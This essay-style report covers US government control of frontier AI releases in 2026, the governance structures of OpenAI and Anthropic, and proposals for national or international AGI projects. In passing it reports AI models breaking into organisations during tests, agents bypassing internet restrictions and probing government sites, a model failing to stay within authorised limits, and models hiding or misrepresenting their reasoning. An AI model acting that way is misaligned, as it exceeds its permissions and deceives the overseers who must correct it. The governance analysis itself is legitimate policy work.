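- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first. With a shared scale, Lutnick and Anthropic could at least have argued about the same thing on 12 June. But the companies drafting the scale will also be subject to its ratings, so the government has good reason to test it independently.

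Anthropic's promises about future models may matter more than the classifier. It committed to giving the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of computing power. It also promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks.

### Customers approved in Washington

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

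Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, although Mythos has fewer safeguards. This order makes some sense if the main question is who is using a model, because the government could draw up a list of Mythos users, which was impossible for a public service like Fable.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol under similar limits on the same day. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, and the government asked it to offer the model first to a small group. OpenAI chose about 20 customers and shared their names with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also describes this as a request. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" and opened the model to the public 13 days later.

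The agencies still had until 1 August to design the voluntary review, so officials were influencing the choice of customers before they had finished the framework that was supposed to govern it. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein had titled their analysis of the executive order and its background "AI Governance by Phone Call" (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*), a description that also fits the arrangement with OpenAI.

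A company can refuse such a request. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But what happened to Anthropic gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree.

The government kept some say over who could use Mythos 5 after the controls were lifted. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials to give the model to more of its American and foreign partners.

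### When Anthropic restricted the Pentagon

A few months earlier, Anthropic had set limits on the government's use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted the model available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

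This label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It does not bar the rest of the federal government from using them.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

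The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, under the other law. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary and authorised. They did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

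The majority has a point, since an army cannot depend on a tool whose maker might disable part of it during an operation. But that risk seems a better reason to write a stricter contract or buy another product than to treat the supplier as a security threat. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, so the Pentagon could plan around them.

In October, seventeen former national security officials, including the former intelligence chief Avril Haines, argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before completing the review the law requires, and that developers would avoid building safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked. They also pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April, a month after the formal decision.

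On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to it. Judge Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September.

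A company's refusal can protect people from government abuse, but the protection is fragile. Anthropic could change its mind, or the Pentagon could buy a model from a supplier with fewer objections.

### What the June ban left alone

The June ban cut off customers within hours. It had much less effect inside Anthropic, where foreign employees could not use the models but their American colleagues could. The licence requirement did not limit what the models did while those colleagues ran them.

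The omission matters because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened in tests. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 was among the models that broke into three organisations during Anthropic's misconfigured tests, and checking customers' nationality would not have prevented those break-ins.

A later agreement addresses this more directly. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By then they are also to announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.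 The accord covers the right subjects, but it is voluntary, and a company that hires its own auditor may choose a lenient one.

### Who came out ahead

The government gained the most. It showed that it could stop a leading model without a new law, and Anthropic then promised it more access to future models. Competitors also had an opportunity, because Fable's customers needed another model for nearly three weeks. The approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back while many of Anthropic's other partners were still waiting.

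Anthropic lost time and probably some business. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry that the government could switch off Anthropic's models at any time. That gave the company a reason to cooperate even where it disagreed.

Foreign customers learned that their access depends on the US government as well as on Anthropic. If enough of them switch to models with downloadable weights, the government will have less control over how people use powerful AI than it had before the ban.

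### The rules in December 2026, and what a statute could add

Most of the American rules for releasing a powerful model are still voluntary.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can the government use it to block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June | Only by imposing new controls |
| Review under the executive order | Finalised in August, voluntary | No |
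| White House accord | Signed in September, voluntary | No |
| American AI Security Act | A bill before Congress | Yes, if it becomes law |

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the review framework was complete but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the start date for companies was also undisclosed. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

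The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. Secrecy about deadlines, or about what happens when a company refuses to take part, is harder to justify. Before the framework was complete, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted doubts about whether it was really voluntary. The executive order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that officials treat unfairly has no legal claim under the order.

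The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 10 November, would make the review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. The review could take 30 days, extendable by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

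This review could take longer than the June shutdown lasted. But a delay before release does less damage than a sudden withdrawal, because customers have not yet built anything on the model.

The deadline protects a developer from endless delay but not from a mistaken decision. To guard against mistakes, the law would also need to require written reasons and allow an independent appeal. Under such a law, the government would have had to state in June which ability it considered too dangerous and why the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic could have answered with its comparison of eight other models, and a judge with security clearance could have examined any secret evidence. Officials could keep an emergency power to stop a model immediately, if the order expired after a few days unless they justified it.

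Anthropic supports something close to this. In its statement on the day of the ban, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Appeals would take time and expert staff, and a developer might use them to keep a dangerous model on sale unless the suspension stayed in force during the appeal.

Customers would need a way to appeal as well. Anthropic could spend two weeks negotiating with the government, whereas Legion LegalTech had to sue.

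## OpenAI and Anthropic: company structures meant to restrain their owners

A government can order a company to stop selling a model, but it usually has little say over how the company uses the model internally. That depends on the chief executive, the directors who can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever elects those directors. In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, so investors can replace directors who give up profits for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to prevent this by letting a separate body choose all or most of their directors.

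### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take outside investment. The non-profit's directors controlled this company and had no duty to increase investors' profits. They chose their own successors, and investors could not remove them.

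OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that went to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have returned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the non-profit would receive the other $2 billion.

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. He returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares in the company. Most of the staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

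The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run a laboratory without the researchers, computers and money that staff and investors supplied. The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because the directors did not publicly accuse Altman of releasing one. Staff might have reacted differently to a failed safety test.

### Two attorneys general and a new company

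OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation based in California, and the attorneys general of both states are responsible for protecting charities' assets. Delaware's review lasted more than a year (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan (Cozen O'Connor, *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*).

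Under the revised plan, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider its stated mission and the people its work affects, as well as its stockholders. At the time of the change, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The restructuring also removed the cap on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in the company's value.

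The foundation owns only about a quarter of the company's shares but controls it because it alone appoints the directors and can remove them. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The most important one requires the company's directors to put the mission ahead of stockholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk rules would permit it.

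However, when the plan took effect, every member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. These directors, including Altman, were supposed to supervise themselves. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the foundation's directors were not also directors of the company. Two independent directors can question the others' decisions, but the others can still outvote them.

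Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, still thought it went against OpenAI's charitable mission but called it a substantial improvement on the first proposal. OpenAI acknowledges in *Built to benefit everyone* that it made several changes because of its talks with the attorneys general. They had this leverage only because OpenAI was a charity, so its unusual structure did affect the outcome, though it took state officials to make use of it.

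Microsoft's influence comes partly from contracts. Under the 2025 deal, it kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reported. The foundation could replace every director, but the new ones would still have to honour these contracts.

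OpenAI may soon have public stockholders too. In June 2026 it announced that it had filed a confidential draft prospectus, but said that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By November its president, Greg Brockman, expected it to be ready to list in 2027, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports. A listing alone would not let stockholders elect directors. But because the draft was confidential, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI meant to change the foundation's powers.

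### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. Their company, founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Instead, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special Class T stock that lets it elect some of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees choose their own successors.

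The Trust gained its power in steps. In late 2023 it elected one of five directors. After Altman's dismissal, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same could happen there, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said the Trust would never be able to dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, even once it elected most of the board. That is true of the Trust itself, but a majority of directors can dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought a similar crisis was possible.

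Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board. After a director left in May, they were down to three of six, according to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics. He also found only three trustees then, and thought they were better qualified in foreign policy and economics than in preventing a loss of control. Their qualifications matter because trustees have to judge which directors would recognise a dangerous model and be willing to stop it.

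### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and its founders sold $81.3 billion of stock to the public, and private buyers invested another $26 billion, but the new owners got very little control. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes five classes of stock.

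| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | 49.9% of the vote on ordinary matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, through a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
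| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's founders own only about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), but their Class F share outvotes all the Class A stock. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so on most matters any four of the seven can decide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot decide alone. If the founders do not reach a majority, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

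Suppose the founders want to release a model but the four directors elected by the Trust think it is unsafe. Those directors can block the release by four votes to three, and they could also dismiss Amodei. Only the Trust can remove them, so the founders cannot replace them in an ordinary stockholder vote and would have to persuade the trustees or change the Trust.

Anthropic's original design allowed a large supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had published few details of this arrangement and had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the company's charter, concludes that the Class T stock lasts until the Trust gives it up, and that Anthropic cannot take away the Trust's powers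 before then. But under that charter, Anthropic had to give the Trust only five days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the voting power.

Both readings date from before the listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust is a much stronger check on outside investors than on founders whose employees support them, as OpenAI's employees supported Altman in 2023. The Trust would be most useful if the founders disagreed with each other or if employees sided with the trustees.

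The founders' control can end if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares cease to exist. The Trust would still elect most of the board, and Class A holders would elect the rest. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

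For now, the founders also have a say in choosing directors. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its rules, including the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

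### What stockholders can still do

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This warning makes a costly pause easier to defend in court, but it doesn't require anyone to order one.

Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its mission. Before the listing, those suing needed to hold at least 2% of the shares between them, which would have been worth about $22 billion at the offer price. The listing lowered the threshold to $2 million of stock, so many more people can now challenge the directors in court, though they can sue over too much caution as well as too little.

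Anthropic's financial commitments may limit it more than its stockholders do. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it could afford to delay a model for several months. A pause long enough to lose many customers would be much harder to sustain, regardless of who elected the directors.

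### The pledge, the pauses and the accord

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, arguing that keeping it would let less careful rivals set the pace. The Trust had not yet elected a majority of the directors, and Anthropic did not cite a request from the trustees among its reasons. The structure was meant to protect the company from commercial pressure, but it did not prevent Anthropic from giving up a safety promise because of competition.

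Both companies did hold work back later in the year, mostly after failures of isolation.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models for deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and some higher-risk training for several weeks |
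| 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 24 November | Anthropic | One stage of a model's early training, to improve security |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). News agencies disagreed about the cause of the September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) linked it to an agent that had reached an outside chatbot during training, while Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) linked it to incidents over the summer.

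GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI later said it had postponed the model to allow more time to meet its safety criteria (Exame, 2026). The foundation's safety committee could have ordered the postponement, but OpenAI's explanation does not mention one. The published reasons suggest that managers made the decision after seeing the test results.

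The committee may still have had some influence. Managers who expect it to reject a model may withdraw the model first, and no public record would show why. But Anthropic, which has a quite different structure, took similar steps after similar incidents, so the incidents are the simpler explanation for both companies' pauses.

These decisions also required relatively little sacrifice. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, weeks after the planned release of GPT-6.1. Neither company has had to choose between withholding a dangerous model and surviving, which is when an independent board would matter most.

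Senior people at both companies have called for wider limits. In September, Amodei argued for slowing the most advanced work, and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that it will not slow down alone. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Exame notes that his proposal does not commit the companies to stopping.

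The voluntary White House accord of 29 September shows even less sign of the two structures' influence. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, none of which has a comparable foundation or trust. Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) that the companies promised a board committee, internal controls and an outside auditor. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's board already had safety committees, so the main addition for these two companies would be the auditor.

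### Employees who want some models kept inside

On 24 November the news site Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said the companies' unreleased models were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research but had become harder to control in tests. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* says some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations of it.

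Some of the employees thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep future models inside the laboratories permanently. Another, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, was to offer only limited scientific, mathematical and business applications. Neither company had adopted any of these ideas for its whole next generation of models.

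OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements might slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Some of the employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. These employees also have money at stake. International Business Times UK reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in early trading on the day the account appeared, though one day's fall can have many causes. Employees who own stock may lose a great deal if their warnings succeed, which makes the warnings more credible and probably less common.

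### What changes when nobody outside can use the model

Keeping a model inside the company greatly reduces misuse by outsiders. If one person in a million would use it for a serious attack, a public service with 100 million users would have about 100 such people. If only 500 employees could use the model, the chance that any of them was such a person would be about 1 in 2,000. The real chance would be higher, because spies would try hard to recruit those employees. Rivals could no longer distill the model by buying its answers, though a thief could still take the weights.

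The number of human users matters much less for loss of control, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Staff may give an internal model more freedom than the models customers use have, and outside researchers cannot examine it and report faults that the company's own tests missed.

A company is also unlikely to leave its best model idle. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company claims it would otherwise lose to its rivals. A model that worked on its successor's training or safety tests could pass on a fault, or hide one, even if the company never released it to customers.

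The mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude to help him prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. According to Exame, the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib say they have verified the proof. A company with exclusive access to such a capable model could also use it to study its competitors, find flaws in their software or plan a political campaign. In the extreme case, a small group might use it to seize power.

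Customers and competitors could not easily discover this, so the company's own directors would matter more than they do for a public model. But the power to halt releases is no use if no release is proposed. OpenAI's safety committee can also demand precautions inside the company, and the directors elected by Anthropic's Trust can question managers. To use these powers, both groups need to know what the model is doing, and they would normally learn it from the managers they are supposed to check.

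Government review might also come too late. The voluntary American process and the proposed American AI Security Act both focus on the period before a release, so a model that is only used internally might never be reviewed. A rule that applied from the start of internal use would cover such models.

The employees who spoke to Axios knew about the unreleased models, but the public learned of their concerns from anonymous interviews rather than from the foundation or the Trust. Both bodies would be better informed if they could send their own experts to inspect the models and if staff could report to them without going through the chief executive.

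## Public and international ownership: from the 1946 atomic plan to a single AGI project

Under OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust, powerful models still belong to private companies. Some people would rather have a government or group of governments own the most dangerous systems. They often cite the 1946 plan in which the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if an international agency took control of the materials needed to make them.

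### Why inspection was not enough

The offer grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential member. The advisers considered letting every country build nuclear plants for peaceful purposes, with inspectors checking that nobody used them for bombs. They rejected this because peaceful and military programmes use the same uranium and many of the same plants, so an inspector would have to guess the owners' intentions. A Los Alamos National Laboratory history describes another worry, that people who only policed the technology might not know enough to recognise new threats.

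The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority. According to *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), the authority would have controlled all the world's uranium and thorium, from mining onwards. It would also have run the dangerous plants and left safer work, such as medical research, to individual countries.

This would have made violations much easier to recognise, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would have been a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also have spread its plants among many countries. If a government had seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have been alerted and would still have had plants on theirs.

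President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had added tougher penalties and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them.

The plan failed largely because of the order of its steps. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb programme while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the existing weapons destroyed first. The two sides were still arguing in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, mainly inspects plants that countries own themselves, an approach Lilienthal's panel had considered inadequate.

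ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. That was true of both sides in 1946, but the atomic plan also failed because it asked the weaker side to take the greater risk first. An AI treaty could repeat this mistake if American companies kept their best models while everyone else stopped training.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the 1946 atomic plan for lessons about AI. They found that radical schemes can win broad support, at least on the surface, when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics are already in crisis. By 1946 people had also seen what atomic bombs did to two cities. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that governments may have to act on a future technology before they have seen such a vivid demonstration of its effects.

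Ownership is another difference. The American government started and ran the atomic bomb project and understood the science, as a columnist points out in Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*. With AI, the government would have to take over work that private companies began and understand better.

### A national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known proposal for a national project. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give their supplies the highest defence priority. The commission gave few details and did not specify who would own the resulting models.

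Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had predicted something similar a few months earlier in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the American government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The companies would probably work with the government much as arms manufacturers do, rather than be seized by it, and their leading researchers would move to a secure site. He thought no start-up could protect AGI from foreign spies or be trusted to command it.

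Sam Altman said early in 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think this very likely. The Pentagon had recently threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The act lets the president require companies to accept government contracts for critical goods. Fortune, as quoted by SoylentNews, called the threat "a sort of soft nationalization".

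A national project would put one government in charge, but it would not end the race between countries. The commission wanted to win that race. If the Chinese government saw an American Manhattan Project, it would have a good reason to start its own.

### MAGIC and other international designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The treaty's signatories would forbid everyone else to train a model above a certain size. This follows the logic of the Atomic Development Authority, because a large training run outside the consortium would be illegal whatever its purpose.

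The limit for a training run would be 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of what Aguirre later suggested. Cloud companies would have to refuse larger runs. Member countries would check one another's enforcement, track advanced chips, and stop selling them to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

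A thousand advanced chips of the kind on sale in 2023 could perform 10²⁴ calculations in about a month, if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. Enforcement would get harder as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, which is close to an estimate that Epoch AI researchers published in 2024, the limit after t months would have to fall to

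C(t) = 10²⁴ · 2^(−t/8)

to keep out the same ability. After four years it would be 64 times lower, and 16 of the same chips could reach it in a month. Many universities and small companies have that many. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that the limit would have to fall and that computing power may eventually become a poor measure of ability.

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If that failed, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Its first products would be narrow scientific systems, perhaps for finding new medicines. All members would share the results, which would give countries without an AI industry a reason to join. General-purpose systems would come later.

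The research would take place on an isolated network at one of the most secure sites in the world. Staff would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which involved about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that secrecy can work. The example is not reassuring because, although most of the public did not learn the secret, Soviet spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on details of the bomb's design.

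Hausenloy and colleagues do not examine whether governments would agree to their proposal. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first banning large training runs at home and then turning those bans into a treaty. That avoids Baruch's mistake, because the leading country would give something up before it asked others to. But the leading country would also risk losing its lead if the others did not follow, so it may be even harder to persuade.

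*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists MAGIC among many ideas for treaties and institutions. Another common model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost of equipment that few of them could afford alone. A CERN for AI could give academics and smaller countries access to large computers. But CERN publishes its results and does not stop anyone else from building a particle accelerator. A laboratory that copied those features would not end an AI race, and publishing its models' weights could spread dangerous abilities.

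Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefer the example of Intelsat. They point out that AGI would have mainly commercial uses, unlike the bomb or a particle accelerator. Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Countries had votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with about 61%. Important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States could block any decision but could not make important ones alone. Its share fell as other countries joined and invested more.

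An AGI project modelled on Intelsat might attract the American government because the United States would have the largest say at first. American allies would have more influence over the project than they have over a private American company. But China, the main rival, may stay out because it would have little reason to accept a minority vote in an American-led project. The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat and set up a competing organisation.

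Avin's *AI Regulation* proposes public ownership only after a private company has built and sold a model. The developer would have the model to itself for some years, as drug companies do with a patented medicine. Auditors would then examine it again in light of experience. If they judged it safe, its weights would become public, but if dangerous, a national body or an international consortium would take it over and operate it. Avin lists bodies ready to do this as "Not Started". Waiting for evidence avoids taking over harmless models, but an audit after years of use may come too late for a dangerous one.

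| Proposal | Who would own or run the system | Could others build one? | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commission, 2024 | Not settled; companies under government contracts | Yes | Money and priority for supplies |
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | The US government together with companies | Yes, abroad | Secrecy and the government's chain of command |
| MAGIC | Countries that sign a treaty | No, above the limit | Limits on computing power and chip exports |
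| CERN for AI | Member countries | Yes | None needed |
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries, with votes by investment | Depends on the agreement | Benefits for members |
| Avin's blueprint | A private developer, then a public body if the model is dangerous | Yes, with permission | Licences, audits and criminal law |

### The case for one owner

Supporters of a single project mainly want to end the race between AI developers. A company that spends six months checking a model may lose customers to one that does not. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, argue that a global limit on computing power would let MAGIC study how to control powerful systems without being drawn into the race.

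A project with no competitors or customers could also accept stricter barriers, including the completely isolated network that RAND's top security level requires. Babcock and colleagues expected that probably nobody in a competitive race would accept the drawbacks of heavy containment.

One set of weights is easier to guard than five, and one project is easier to stop. If MAGIC found that a training method produced deceptive models, it could end the method's use with a single decision, whereas five companies would each have to notice the problem and act on it.

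Suppose each of five projects has an independent 2% chance of losing control of a system in a way nobody can reverse. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

compared with 2% for a single project. The independence assumption matters here. If all five used the same flawed method, they might fail together, and the combined chance would be closer to 2%. A single project might also be more careless than the best of the five, with nobody outside able to compare its work with another laboratory's.

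Hausenloy and colleagues admit that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would make security harder.

### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most detailed objection in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report. They argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy.

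A ruler who wants to ignore the law currently needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to seize power in Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

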